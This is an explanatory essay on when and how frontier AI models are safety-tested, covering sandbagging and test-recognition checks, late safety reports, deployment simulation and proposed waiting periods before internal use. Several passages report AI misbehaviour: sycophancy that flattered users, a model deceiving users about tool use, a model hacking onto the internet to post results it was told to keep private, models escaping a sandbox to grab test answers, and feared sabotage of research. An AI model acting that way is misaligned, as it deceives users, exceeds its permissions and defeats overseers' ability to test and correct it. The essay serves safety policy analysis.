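Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic accepted that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it, and grading 10,000 transcripts the same way would not have fixed that.

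Similarly, if a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, longer testing may only produce more examples of good behaviour. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of bad behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common. The true effect could be larger if thezvi is right that the suppression mostly stopped the model from mentioning tests and did little to stop it from recognising them.

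Researchers disagree about how serious a problem test recognition is. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks models probably recognise tests because evaluators keep using similar wording and set-ups. If he is right, more realistic tests can fix much of the problem. These take time to build, which would be a further reason to give evaluators longer. If models learn to recognise even realistic tests, extra time will help much less, and developers will need other evidence, such as records of how a model behaves in real work.

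Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, accepts that test results are hard to apply outside the settings that produced them. He still told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. An evaluation can therefore support some conclusions even if it hasn't solved every problem caused by models recognizing tests.

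### Testing a version that will change

A long testing period can also give misleading results. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 working days that the version tested is too different from the one released. A developer that keeps improving the model until the last week can't give outsiders a month with the final version unless it delays the launch.

Anthropic partly avoided this problem by testing several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training. Some did better in biology and others in hacking or independent work. Its final assessment used the highest score any of them achieved, which is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. Outsiders could do something similar by building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint and then repeating the important ones on the final model, which should take days rather than weeks.

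The highest score from earlier snapshots is less useful for judging how a model behaves. The last round of training can introduce unwanted behavior that no earlier test will have measured. Developers also combine changes they have tested separately, and these can have different effects together, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

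Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had its own experts talk to the model, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern. It chose the favourable results over the experts' impressions and launched the update.

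OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The tests before launch had missed the bad behavior, which emerged within a few days of widespread use.

A longer user trial might not have helped. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped push the model towards flattery, so another month of ratings could have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. A test for sycophancy would have been much more useful, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that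 work was not yet part of its launch checks.

With another week, the experts might have turned their vague concern into examples that somebody could have used to build a quick test. But OpenAI's leaders would first have had to treat the concern as a reason to wait. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its process. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement and the user trials look good. Under that rule, the company could have held back the April update without further testing.

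## Releases that came before the tests or the safety report

OpenAI had test results to consider before it released the GPT-4o update. In other cases, a company released a model to the public before publishing any results or before finishing its tests. Tests run after release can't affect the decision to release, but a late report may describe tests that the company finished beforehand. On launch day, outsiders can't tell which has happened, because no results have been published in either case.

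A late safety report does harm because, until it appears, customers can't judge the model's risks and outside researchers can't point out weak tests. But releasing a model whose dangers nobody has measured is worse.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free, according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

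On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, add that the spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch. According to TIME, she described experimental releases as limited, but days earlier Google had given this one to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

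Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced this with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google later told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had also shared the model with UK AISI, but only after the release. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini, so people could reasonably have expected the institute to test this one before launch. TIME does not report when the other three groups had access.

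### Unfinished tests or a policy of publishing late

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered two explanations for the late card (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still have been running them in mid-April. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all Google users had the model.

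The second explanation can't be quite right as stated, because all of Google's free users had the model by early April. A policy based on the model's label would fit better. The first card appeared on the day Google launched the "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. This slightly favours the policy explanation, unless Google was waiting for test results before it changed the label. The detailed results came 12 days later, which is weak evidence that some tests were unfinished, though writing up results also takes time.

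The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) suggests a third explanation. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests models for four kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. For each risk, it defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore tests models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, not necessarily before every release.

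Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. By that reasoning, Google could have followed its own method and still tested 2.5 for dangerous abilities after the launch. In Google's tests, 2.5 reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels but not the level itself. If those tests ended after the 25 March launch, the public was using the model before Google knew it had reached the alert threshold. Google responded to the result by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

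Google very probably ran its routine safety tests before the release, since a spokesperson and a senior manager both said on the record in April that it had tested the model. The evidence that it had also finished its dangerous-capability tests, which it runs under the Frontier Safety Framework, is much weaker. The spokesperson named "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", and the card lists both separately from the Framework tests.

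Google's internal records could help distinguish between the three explanations. The most useful would be the start and end times of each dangerous-capability test and the name of the checkpoint tested. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council makes release decisions, so the documents it had when it approved this release would also help. Complete results for 2.5 would support the policy explanation, while reliance on the results for 2.0 would support the third. The length of the delay doesn't help distinguish between them, because a late report would be expected under all three.

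### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including former Defence Secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety-reporting pledges it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

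The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. It also asked Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each release, with exact dates. The last request would have been the most useful for establishing what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a timetable for reports would show only when Google published them.

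Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers. It added that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". That statement is accurate, but a reader would probably assume that UK AISI's checks came before the release.

The British government had been milder in July, when the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government expected every company that had signed the Seoul commitments to keep them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

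### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, offering it first to Pro subscribers (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). It published the safety report, *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on 25 February, 23 days later (TIME counts 22). That same day, OpenAI extended the tool from the $200-a-month Pro plan to the $20-a-month Plus plan, as the software blogger Willison (2025) noted.

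OpenAI states in the card that it carried out "rigorous safety testing" and reviews before the Pro launch, including evaluations for catastrophic risks, and that it did more human probing and automated tests of "select risks" before the wider release. If this account is accurate, Pro users got access before the report was published, but only some of the testing took place after the Pro launch. OpenAI also gave Transformer's author some information about the tests on request, which makes it a little more likely that the tests predate the card.

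OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plan to publish a safety report. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did beat it on many benchmarks, but Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that limit.

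Willison reports that GPT-4.1 was publicly available under the codename Quasar for two weeks before its official launch, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside research teams independently found signs after the launch that the model could be more misaligned (more prone to unwanted behaviour) than GPT-4o. These findings don't show that OpenAI skipped its tests, but a published safety report would have let the researchers compare their results with the company's own.

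xAI launched Grok 4 around 9 July 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the launch on 10 July. The model still had no system card on 17 July, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", about six weeks after the launch, but TIME's article about the letter of 29 August says that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. The report was therefore at least a week late and probably six weeks or more. xAI was more explicit about the timing of tests for its next model. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company evaluated safety-relevant behaviour "prior to release".

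### A disputed case from 2026

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reports that it was the company's second release in a row without a model card. Yet xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 carries the date of the launch. The card may have gone online later that day, or later that week with the launch date on it, or Forkast's writer may have overlooked it. A copy that somebody saved on 12 August would settle the question.

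xAI revised the card on 17 August. Its list of changes includes corrected results for four evaluations, one of them on self-harm, and results from a benchmark that had not been in the card before. If the errors were already there when xAI approved the launch, the company relied on some wrong numbers, although the corrections may have been small. A report can therefore be on time and still not contain the results that the company later stands by.

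### Microsoft's trial in India and Anthropic's late evaluation

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the release informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

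Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that the trial had used GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the New Yorker published its investigation. Some safety testing may well have taken place before the trial, but a safety board can't act on test results if the company releases the model without asking the board. The denial also shows that a company's unsupported statement is weak evidence, even on a simple question such as which model people were using.

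In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished an evaluation days late. This lapse is much less serious, because the evaluation apparently missed a deadline in Anthropic's own safety policy, not a launch date. Anthropic also chose to disclose the lapse, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

### Releases with a report on the day

These cases became known because journalists and campaigners noticed that something was missing, and reports published on time rarely make news. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and that other companies worried him too. The table therefore includes some releases that went as promised.

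| Model | Public release | Safety report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025, Pro plan only | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with details on 28 April | 22 days, or 34 for the details |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025, after two weeks under a codename | None planned | No report |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | None |
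| Grok 4 | About 9 July 2025 | Last updated 20 August 2025 | Probably six weeks or more |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Same day | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Dated the same day, but disputed | Unclear |

Willison linked to the Gemini 3 Pro card on the day of that model's release, so Google did better with its next major version. OpenAI released o3 with a card and GPT-4.1 without one in the same week, so it clearly could produce a report on time but decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one. Much of the disagreement in these cases is about which releases need a report. Google exempted an "experimental" model for a while, and OpenAI exempted one that it did not consider "frontier". Both companies made that judgement themselves, about models that many people were using.

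### Why some testing has to follow release

A developer that finishes every planned test before launch still has good reasons to keep testing. Users try things that testers never thought of, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and some failures are too rare to show up in advance. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. If 100 million people then have one conversation each, there will be about ten failures.

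Updates are another reason. When Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a new one in May, it repeated some of its cyber tests and checked the new version for child safety. For most other dangerous abilities, it relied on the March results. On one cyber benchmark, the new version solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty tasks, up from 11, but 5 of the 8 easy ones, down from 6. Differences that small could easily be chance, so they give little reason to think the update made the model more dangerous, but Google had to test again to find that out.

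But a developer can learn some of what real use would reveal without exposing the public to the new model, by replaying past conversations.

### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers described a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

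1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the prediction.
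5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The researchers tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard "challenging prompts", real user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

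The simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts, which is close to chance. That comparison covers only disallowed content, the one area for which OpenAI had challenging prompts. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Its predicted rates were generally within two to five times the real ones.

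The simulation did not beat a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many respects, so the simple forecast was hard to beat. Where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer on 8 of 11 kinds. These larger changes matter most to a safety tester, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a new problem.

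The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated conditions and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that the automatic search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

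None of these was strictly a prediction made before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model came out. They tested the method on the other three releases after those had launched. The study is good evidence that the method can work before a launch, but a stronger test would be a forecast that OpenAI publishes on or before launch day and later checks.

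The method also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the results correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better. An outside evaluator could use this as a rough early warning, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to approve a release.

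Simulation cannot replace tests for rare and severe dangers. It covers only situations that resemble past conversations, so it may miss dangers from a new ability, such as control of a new tool. Its results also depend on the grader, which often needs access to the model's reasoning to detect deception.

### Continued testing and postponed testing

Testing after release is continued testing if it adds to the results the company had when it decided to launch, and postponed testing if it produces results the company should have had before deciding. OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with real conversations is continued testing, because nobody could have run it earlier. A standard test of whether a model helps with weapons, run a week after launch, would be postponed testing unless the company already had good evidence that the model was safe in that respect.

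The clearest way to distinguish postponed tests from continuing work is for the company to list, before launch, the results its release decision depends on. If a test on that list finishes after launch, the company has postponed it. Without such a list, the company can describe any test finished after launch as continuing work, and a critic can describe it as proof that the company launched too soon.

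Some tests happen between the stages of a release. OpenAI ran extra tests of Deep Research after Pro subscribers had started using it but before launching it on the Plus plan. This order is reasonable if the remaining risks grow with the number of users, or if OpenAI could fix them quickly, as it did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. It is much less reasonable for a danger that a single user could cause, because OpenAI could not take back weapon instructions that the model had already given someone.

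By the same standard, UK AISI's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as postponed if Google needed an independent check on severe risks and had no other. If Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis had tested the model for those risks before 25 March, UK AISI's work was closer to a useful second opinion.

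## Use inside the company before testing is finished

A developer's staff usually start using a model before the public does, so a test that finishes before release may still come months after the model was first used. METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research dated each internal model by the day most of the company's employees could use it. On that basis, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* puts an early version of Claude Mythos in late February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from the public until June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An outside evaluator who tested Mythos in May could truthfully have called the work a pre-deployment evaluation, even though most employees would already have had an early version for more than two months.

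There have been other cases besides Mythos. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on AECI, a capability index. Holding a model back for safety reasons widens this gap if staff keep using it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

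### Harm that doesn't need a release

METR tested GPT-5 after the best time to guard against theft or harmful internal use had passed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued against treating release as the deadline for testing. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, for example if employees misuse it in secret or the model itself sabotages research. Cars and toys mainly endanger their customers, so it makes sense to test them just before they go on sale. METR wants developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considers testing before public release necessary, because that can catch dangers such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

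Even that deadline is too late to guard against theft. A company can end the danger from internal use by no longer using the model, but somebody can steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore also recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, and securing the weights before building anything more powerful.

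Sabotage matters more now that models write much of the code used to build their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a model could alter a few numbers or bury an inconvenient result. Researchers would struggle to notice because they don't know the right answer in advance. If a model did this in its first week of internal use, the damage could carry over into the next model even if the company later withdrew the sabotaging model.

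There is little public evidence on how often companies test models before using them internally. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records companies' answers on whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said they came after. Another answered "partial", meaning that outside tests for scheming, cyberattack ability and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as being in a test) all came before. More recently, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He cited no specific case, so the survey answers are better evidence, although they are older and come from the companies themselves.

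### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days in July 2026. Only the first is good evidence for testing before internal use, though people often mention them together.

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The company had told the model to keep some benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. According to Transformer, this happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, so no later than about 11 May. OpenAI had publicised the same model's mathematical work in May without mentioning any misconduct. OpenAI later improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use.

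A check before internal use might have caught this, if the model had behaved the same way in the check. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon found the withdrawal somewhat reassuring, because the company had given up a popular tool even though doing so hurt its own research. The withdrawal suggests that OpenAI will act on a bad finding, but OpenAI made this finding only after the model had got out.

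OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how its models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They escaped from an isolated environment and reached a database that included the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

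This harm happened during a safety test. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Some Claude models also hacked three companies during tests. Gioino reports that, according to Anthropic, those models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. A rule requiring testing before internal use would not have prevented either incident, and without better containment, earlier testing might only have made the break-ins happen sooner.

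In a later incident, on 20 September, a model still in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation.

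### Reviews before internal use

OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before most staff can use it. It introduced this "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The word "broader" suggests that a smaller group could use Astra before it passed.

The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November apply the same idea to every move between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The move into internal deployment matters a great deal because the model can then reach more. OpenAI now keeps its frontier models off the live internet during training, but employees can connect a model in internal use to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's summary of the post. At that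 stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on live monitoring, which covers all internal deployments that use tools.

At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. A model therefore moves to the next stage when OpenAI is satisfied, however long that takes. This is sensible if the evidence is good, because a harmless model needn't wait and a worrying one can be held back for months. But the people judging the evidence work for a company that wants to use the model.

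Less is public about Anthropic's checks at this stage. The company has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum standard.

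### A fixed waiting period

A regulator could set a minimum number of days for testing a model instead of asking whether it has passed a review. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) has the most detailed version of this idea. For each checkpoint, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact file. For the next X days, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature would set X, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

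Suppose X is 10 and a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March. Staff can use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. The developer never has to stop training, because further training of a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as internal use. However, its staff always use a version that is at least ten days old.

annawang considered a stricter rule that would also block the training of the next checkpoint, and rejected it for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also pile up during the delay, and the next model might then improve in one large jump.

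The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would also set a minimum level of ability, so that it didn't cover large numbers of harmless models. Comparing against the last model that waited would prevent developers from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" meant 5 points on some index, and each new model improved by 2 points. The first two would not be covered, but the third would be, because it would be 6 points above the last model that waited.

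But someone has to measure those points before the wait begins, and the developer is the first to judge whether a model is covered. If the developer claims that a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, the developer would face a penalty, which annawang leaves undecided. The penalty would have to be large, since weeks of early use of a much better model could be worth a great deal.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage that a newly patched one could stop. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

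That exception doesn't cover ordinary repairs. Any change to a model's weights produces a new hash, so a developer that fixes a minor flaw on day nine would have to wait another ten days, and might be tempted to use the flawed version instead. annawang mentions that the wait could start from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. That would remove the temptation, but the auditor would then have to judge similarity as well as compare hashes.

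A filed hash also can't show that nobody used the model during the wait, or that anybody tested it properly. Somebody would have to check the company's access records and test logs. A minimum wait also doesn't settle what happens if the tests go badly. thezvi worries that mandatory tests and audits may lack "teeth", and a wait has the same weakness if the company can deploy the model on day eleven whatever the tests found. The wait therefore needs to be combined with something like OpenAI's reviews, or with a government power to block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which Amodei wants governments to have.

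A longer wait also makes it more likely that a team will find a hidden problem. If finding one takes 60 days on average, as in the earlier calculation, the team has about a 15% chance of finding it during a 10-day wait and about a 78% chance during a 90-day wait. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find quickly, for instance in how they work in large groups, on long tasks or with memory of earlier work, and so thinks X should perhaps rise over time.

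### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. One is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

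Anthropic is also voluntarily trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to develop its successors, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt.

| Rule | Length | What it blocks | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
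| annawang's proposal | 10 days at first, possibly 90 later | All other internal use | Safety testing and further training |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Using the model to improve future frontier models | Other internal uses, as he words it |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Research aimed at developing future models | Alignment, security and safety work |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Until the model passes | Practical work by employees | Research in sandboxes |

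annawang's rule is meant to give testers time before a model can do harm inside the company, whereas Amodei calls his proposal a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company could obey Amodei's rule without testing the model at all during the wait.

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule alone, a new model could spend its first day writing code for alignment research or changing the company's security systems. A model with bad aims could do some of its worst damage there, by weakening the tools people would later use to catch it. The trial therefore offers little protection against sabotage unless Anthropic also checks the model before giving it that work.

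There is still a good argument for exempting safety research. Researchers have to use a new model to study it, and they may need its help to keep up with the models they are trying to make safe. A narrower exemption could let them study the new model but require them to use an older one for the rest of their work.

### Lost speed, relabelled research and rivals

A wait slows a company down, which is what Amodei intends. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. The automation of white-collar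 work is delayed by more than the length of the wait, presumably because the company has to wait again with each new model.

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement. Lifland considers the delay a benefit and wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. For someone who mainly wants time for testing, the delay is a drawback, but two weeks seems a small one in exchange for checking a model that will help to build all the later ones.

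Companies could also label capability research as safety research. For example, a team could spend the wait building a program that runs experiments faster and call it safety research, even though it is useful for both. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and that nobody outside can watch it do so. The second objection is a little too strong, because Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and an evaluator with enough access could look at what the model did in those 14 days. annawang's rule would be easier to enforce because it allows only safety testing and further training, but a company could still label ordinary work as a test of how the model performs at it.

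The hardest problem is that a company that delays alone may lose ground to rivals that use each model the day it is ready. Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, and Global News attributes the gap to this kind of commercial pressure. Amodei responds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. A law requiring a wait would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

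How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. A wait of two or three months is much less demanding. thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. If they are right, competition with China is a good reason to keep the wait short rather than skip it.

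Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Public release would then again be the right deadline for testing, at least for the danger that an untested model sabotages AI research. Outsiders could also examine the models that companies were using to build the next ones. But companies would have a strong new reason to release models early, because they couldn't use them for research until then. Some companies have already cut testing short to meet a launch date.

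## Why testing gets shortened or postponed

A developer bears all the losses from delaying a launch, but the harm from a missed problem also falls on customers, rivals and the public. The developer therefore has a reason to stop testing earlier than everyone else would want, even if its staff take the dangers seriously.

### Rivals, revenue and computing power

Delaying a release for more testing can be expensive. Anthropic finished training the first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

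Rival launches can now be days apart. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Such a comparison loses its value once the rival releases something better. The dates don't prove that OpenAI hurried, because it was also replacing a model whose release it had cancelled in September.

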